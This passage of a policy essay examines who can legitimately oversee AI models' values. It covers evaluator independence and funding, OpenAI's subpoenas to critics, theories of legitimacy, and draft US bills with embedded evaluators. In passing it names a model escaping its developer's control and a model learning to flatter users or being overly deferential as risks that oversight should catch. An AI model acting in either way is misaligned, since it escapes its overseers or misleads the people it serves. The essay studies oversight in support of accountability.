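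AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading developer know best how to test its models. They are right, but hiring from a small pool of industry insiders is also how regulators in many industries come to share the industry's views. Even an evaluator funded by donations needs the developer to grant it access for its next evaluation.

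Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic is paying it to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In December 2025 the two had already announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, including financial independence from the company it examines. It is hard to see how Accenture meets that test. Anthropic seems to know this. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

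The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, has the opposite problem. Most of its money came from a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million. Musk was an early donor too, but the institute's experts still gave his company xAI an F. With so much money, the institute can annoy any developer without endangering its funding, but it also doesn't need to persuade members or subscribers that it speaks for them.

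Campaign groups make the widest claims about whom they represent. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The coalition said that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust, and it cited rising public concern and the future of American communities, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The public did not elect these groups to represent it, and some of them are research groups without a mass membership. But they asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and groups that ask elected politicians to decide need much less of a mandate than groups that announce that a model is acceptable.

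### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to investigate at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. It served the subpoenas while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring.

Nathan Calvin, then the lawyer for Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI laws, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. It demanded his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. At the time, Encode was supporting the bill that became California's AI transparency law. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about its restructuring. Both groups said Musk did not fund them.

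OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, that several groups had begun to oppose the restructuring at about the same time, and that OpenAI wanted to find out who was paying them and whether Musk was involved. He called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

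OpenAI was entitled to ask about the watchdogs' funding. If a rival had been secretly funding one, the public would have wanted to know. But a list of the journalists and officials a group has spoken to reveals much more than its funding sources, and could deter other employees from bringing it their concerns. Even an unsuccessful demand takes up the time of a group with few staff. Watchdogs could weaken the case for such demands by routinely publishing their donors' names.

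### Who has to agree to a model's values?

Even if a watchdog is honest, well funded and independent, its approval could make a model's values legitimate only on some views of where legitimacy comes from.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that legitimacy has to come from the public. In his view, a constitution written by a private company, however sensible, cannot have real authority over people because it does not come from the political community that has to live with it. He also thinks that neural networks are too opaque for their individual decisions to come with proper reasons. He proposes that citizens help write the constitution and that "AI courts" settle hard cases, creating examples that models could learn from. On this view, a watchdog can check that developers obey the public's constitution but cannot take the public's place. Abiri's proposal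 is easiest to imagine inside one country, because a model used in nearly every country has no single political community. The citizens writing the constitution may also have already picked up some of their opinions from AI.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, philosophers who work for Google, argue instead in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that an AI system's values need a justification that works for everyone the system affects, including people with very different beliefs and people who never use it. They propose a fair process for choosing principles. This gives watchdogs a larger role, because they can look for people for whom the justification doesn't work. If a model always advises tenants to settle with their landlords, a housing charity can explain why a tenant facing an illegal eviction has no reason to accept that rule. But a developer could decide for itself that its reasons are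 good enough, and people can have good reasons to accept a rule without ever having agreed to it.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes between what a power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. A watchdog can investigate a model's purpose and the developer's procedures, but even if it finds both excellent, a private company still decides how a billion people's assistant behaves. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar also argues that the powerful owe an explanation to the whole community, not just to one unhappy user, because citizens need it to judge whether they are being governed properly.

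Others rely on the ability to challenge AI. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), for example, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a legal right to contest decisions by AI. Such a right suits someone whose loan application a computer has rejected, since there is one decision, one person with a grievance and a possible remedy. It works less well for challenging a model's general values. If a model is slightly too deferential in every conversation, no single user has lost enough to bring a complaint, so a group would have to bring one on behalf of them all. Even Philip Pettit, whose theory gives contestation its strongest role, pairs it with elections.

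Abiri best answers the question of who may decide. But most developers already have models in use that no public has authorised, and until that changes, people need some way to tell a defensible value from an indefensible one. The demand for justification and the right to challenge could both help, if watchdogs had the means to make them work.

### Five conditions

Watchdogs first need access to more than the finished model. People cannot challenge a rule they don't know about, and testing the model may not reveal it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some dangers depend on what the company does around the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. To scrutinize a model's values, watchdogs need the training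 data, the instructions to raters and any internal rules that the published specification leaves out.

Second, a watchdog needs an income that the developer does not control. Companies that sell securities usually pay the agencies that rate those securities, and can hire a different agency next time. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasting was also to blame, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the source of the money matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) had some factories use auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to surprise checks. These auditors were about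 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the change in payment alone.

Watchdogs also need standards that the model has not influenced, because observers who slowly adapt to a model can miss even a large drift in its values. A text with a known date, a law against discrimination or a panel of people who rarely use AI would each provide a more stable standard. People can still change the standard, as long as they do so openly and can compare the new version with the old one.

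Fourth, watchdogs need developers to have a duty to answer them. A company that can ignore criticism has little reason to find out whether it is right. AI developers should have to reply in public, by a deadline, to serious findings about their models, much as the Swiss government had to justify its climate policy before the European Court of Human Rights. Someone other than the developer should then decide whether the reply is good enough.

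Finally, someone outside the company must be able to impose a halt. The experiments in Uganda and Brazil suggest that scrutiny does little when those under scrutiny face no bad consequences. The watchdog doesn't need the power to impose a halt, and probably shouldn't have it. A campaign group that could switch off a model used by a billion people would need a far stronger mandate than any such group has. It makes more sense for the watchdog to bring evidence to a court or regulator that the public can hold to account.

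These conditions support one another. An evaluator with complete access but no independent income may keep quiet about what it sees. If it has both but nobody has to respond to its findings, the public gets a well-informed report but the model stays the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point from an evaluator's perspective, warning that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

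### Evaluators inside the companies

The proposals that come closest to these conditions would put evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic already has such an arrangement with METR, but it is voluntary. Amodei's November plan includes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for a future law. The others are risk assessments, outside audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development at the frontier.

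Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a more detailed bill that Anthropic had quietly shown Congress in October. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. If they found a listed risk that was imminent, such as a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, they would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law treats as catastrophic.

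Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The payment rule is also weak, because a developer that cannot pay for a good result can still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, as the rating agencies' clients did.

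The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Companies would also have to report incidents, violations would bring civil penalties, and states could pass stronger laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

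| Condition | Anthropic's current arrangements | Anthropic's October draft bill | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Periodic evaluations of the company and its models | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Independent income | METR takes no money from developers; Anthropic pays Accenture | Developers may pay their evaluators | Evaluators work for the government |
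| Outside standards | None agreed yet | Limits on deaths and damage | Safety standards set by the government |
| Duty to answer | Voluntary | Evaluators must report imminent risks | Incident reports, penalties and liability |
| Power to halt | Anthropic | The government, in an imminent emergency | The Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act does best on almost every count, but it is still a draft. Hashim and colleagues note that the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. A developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers, so much would depend on who chose and paid them. Massachusetts may act first. Its Senate has passed a rule requiring independent evaluators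 to test the most capable models, but the rule will lapse unless the state's House agrees by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

Government evaluators would be independent of the developer but not of the government. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for wanting limits on how the military used Claude, so a government official inside the company might not be the best person to report that a model had become too helpful to the state. Having private watchdogs as well as official ones would reduce this danger, especially if both could publish their findings.

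These proposals all mainly address catastrophes. An evaluator under the SAFE AI Act might stop a model that could help build a biological weapon, but would probably have no grounds to object to one that had learned to flatter its users. To address this gap, evaluators could check whether a model follows its published specification, look for rules the developer has left out of it, and require the developer to explain any difference in public. This narrower rule would be safer than letting officials choose a model's opinions, which would allow a government to shape what a billion people hear about it.
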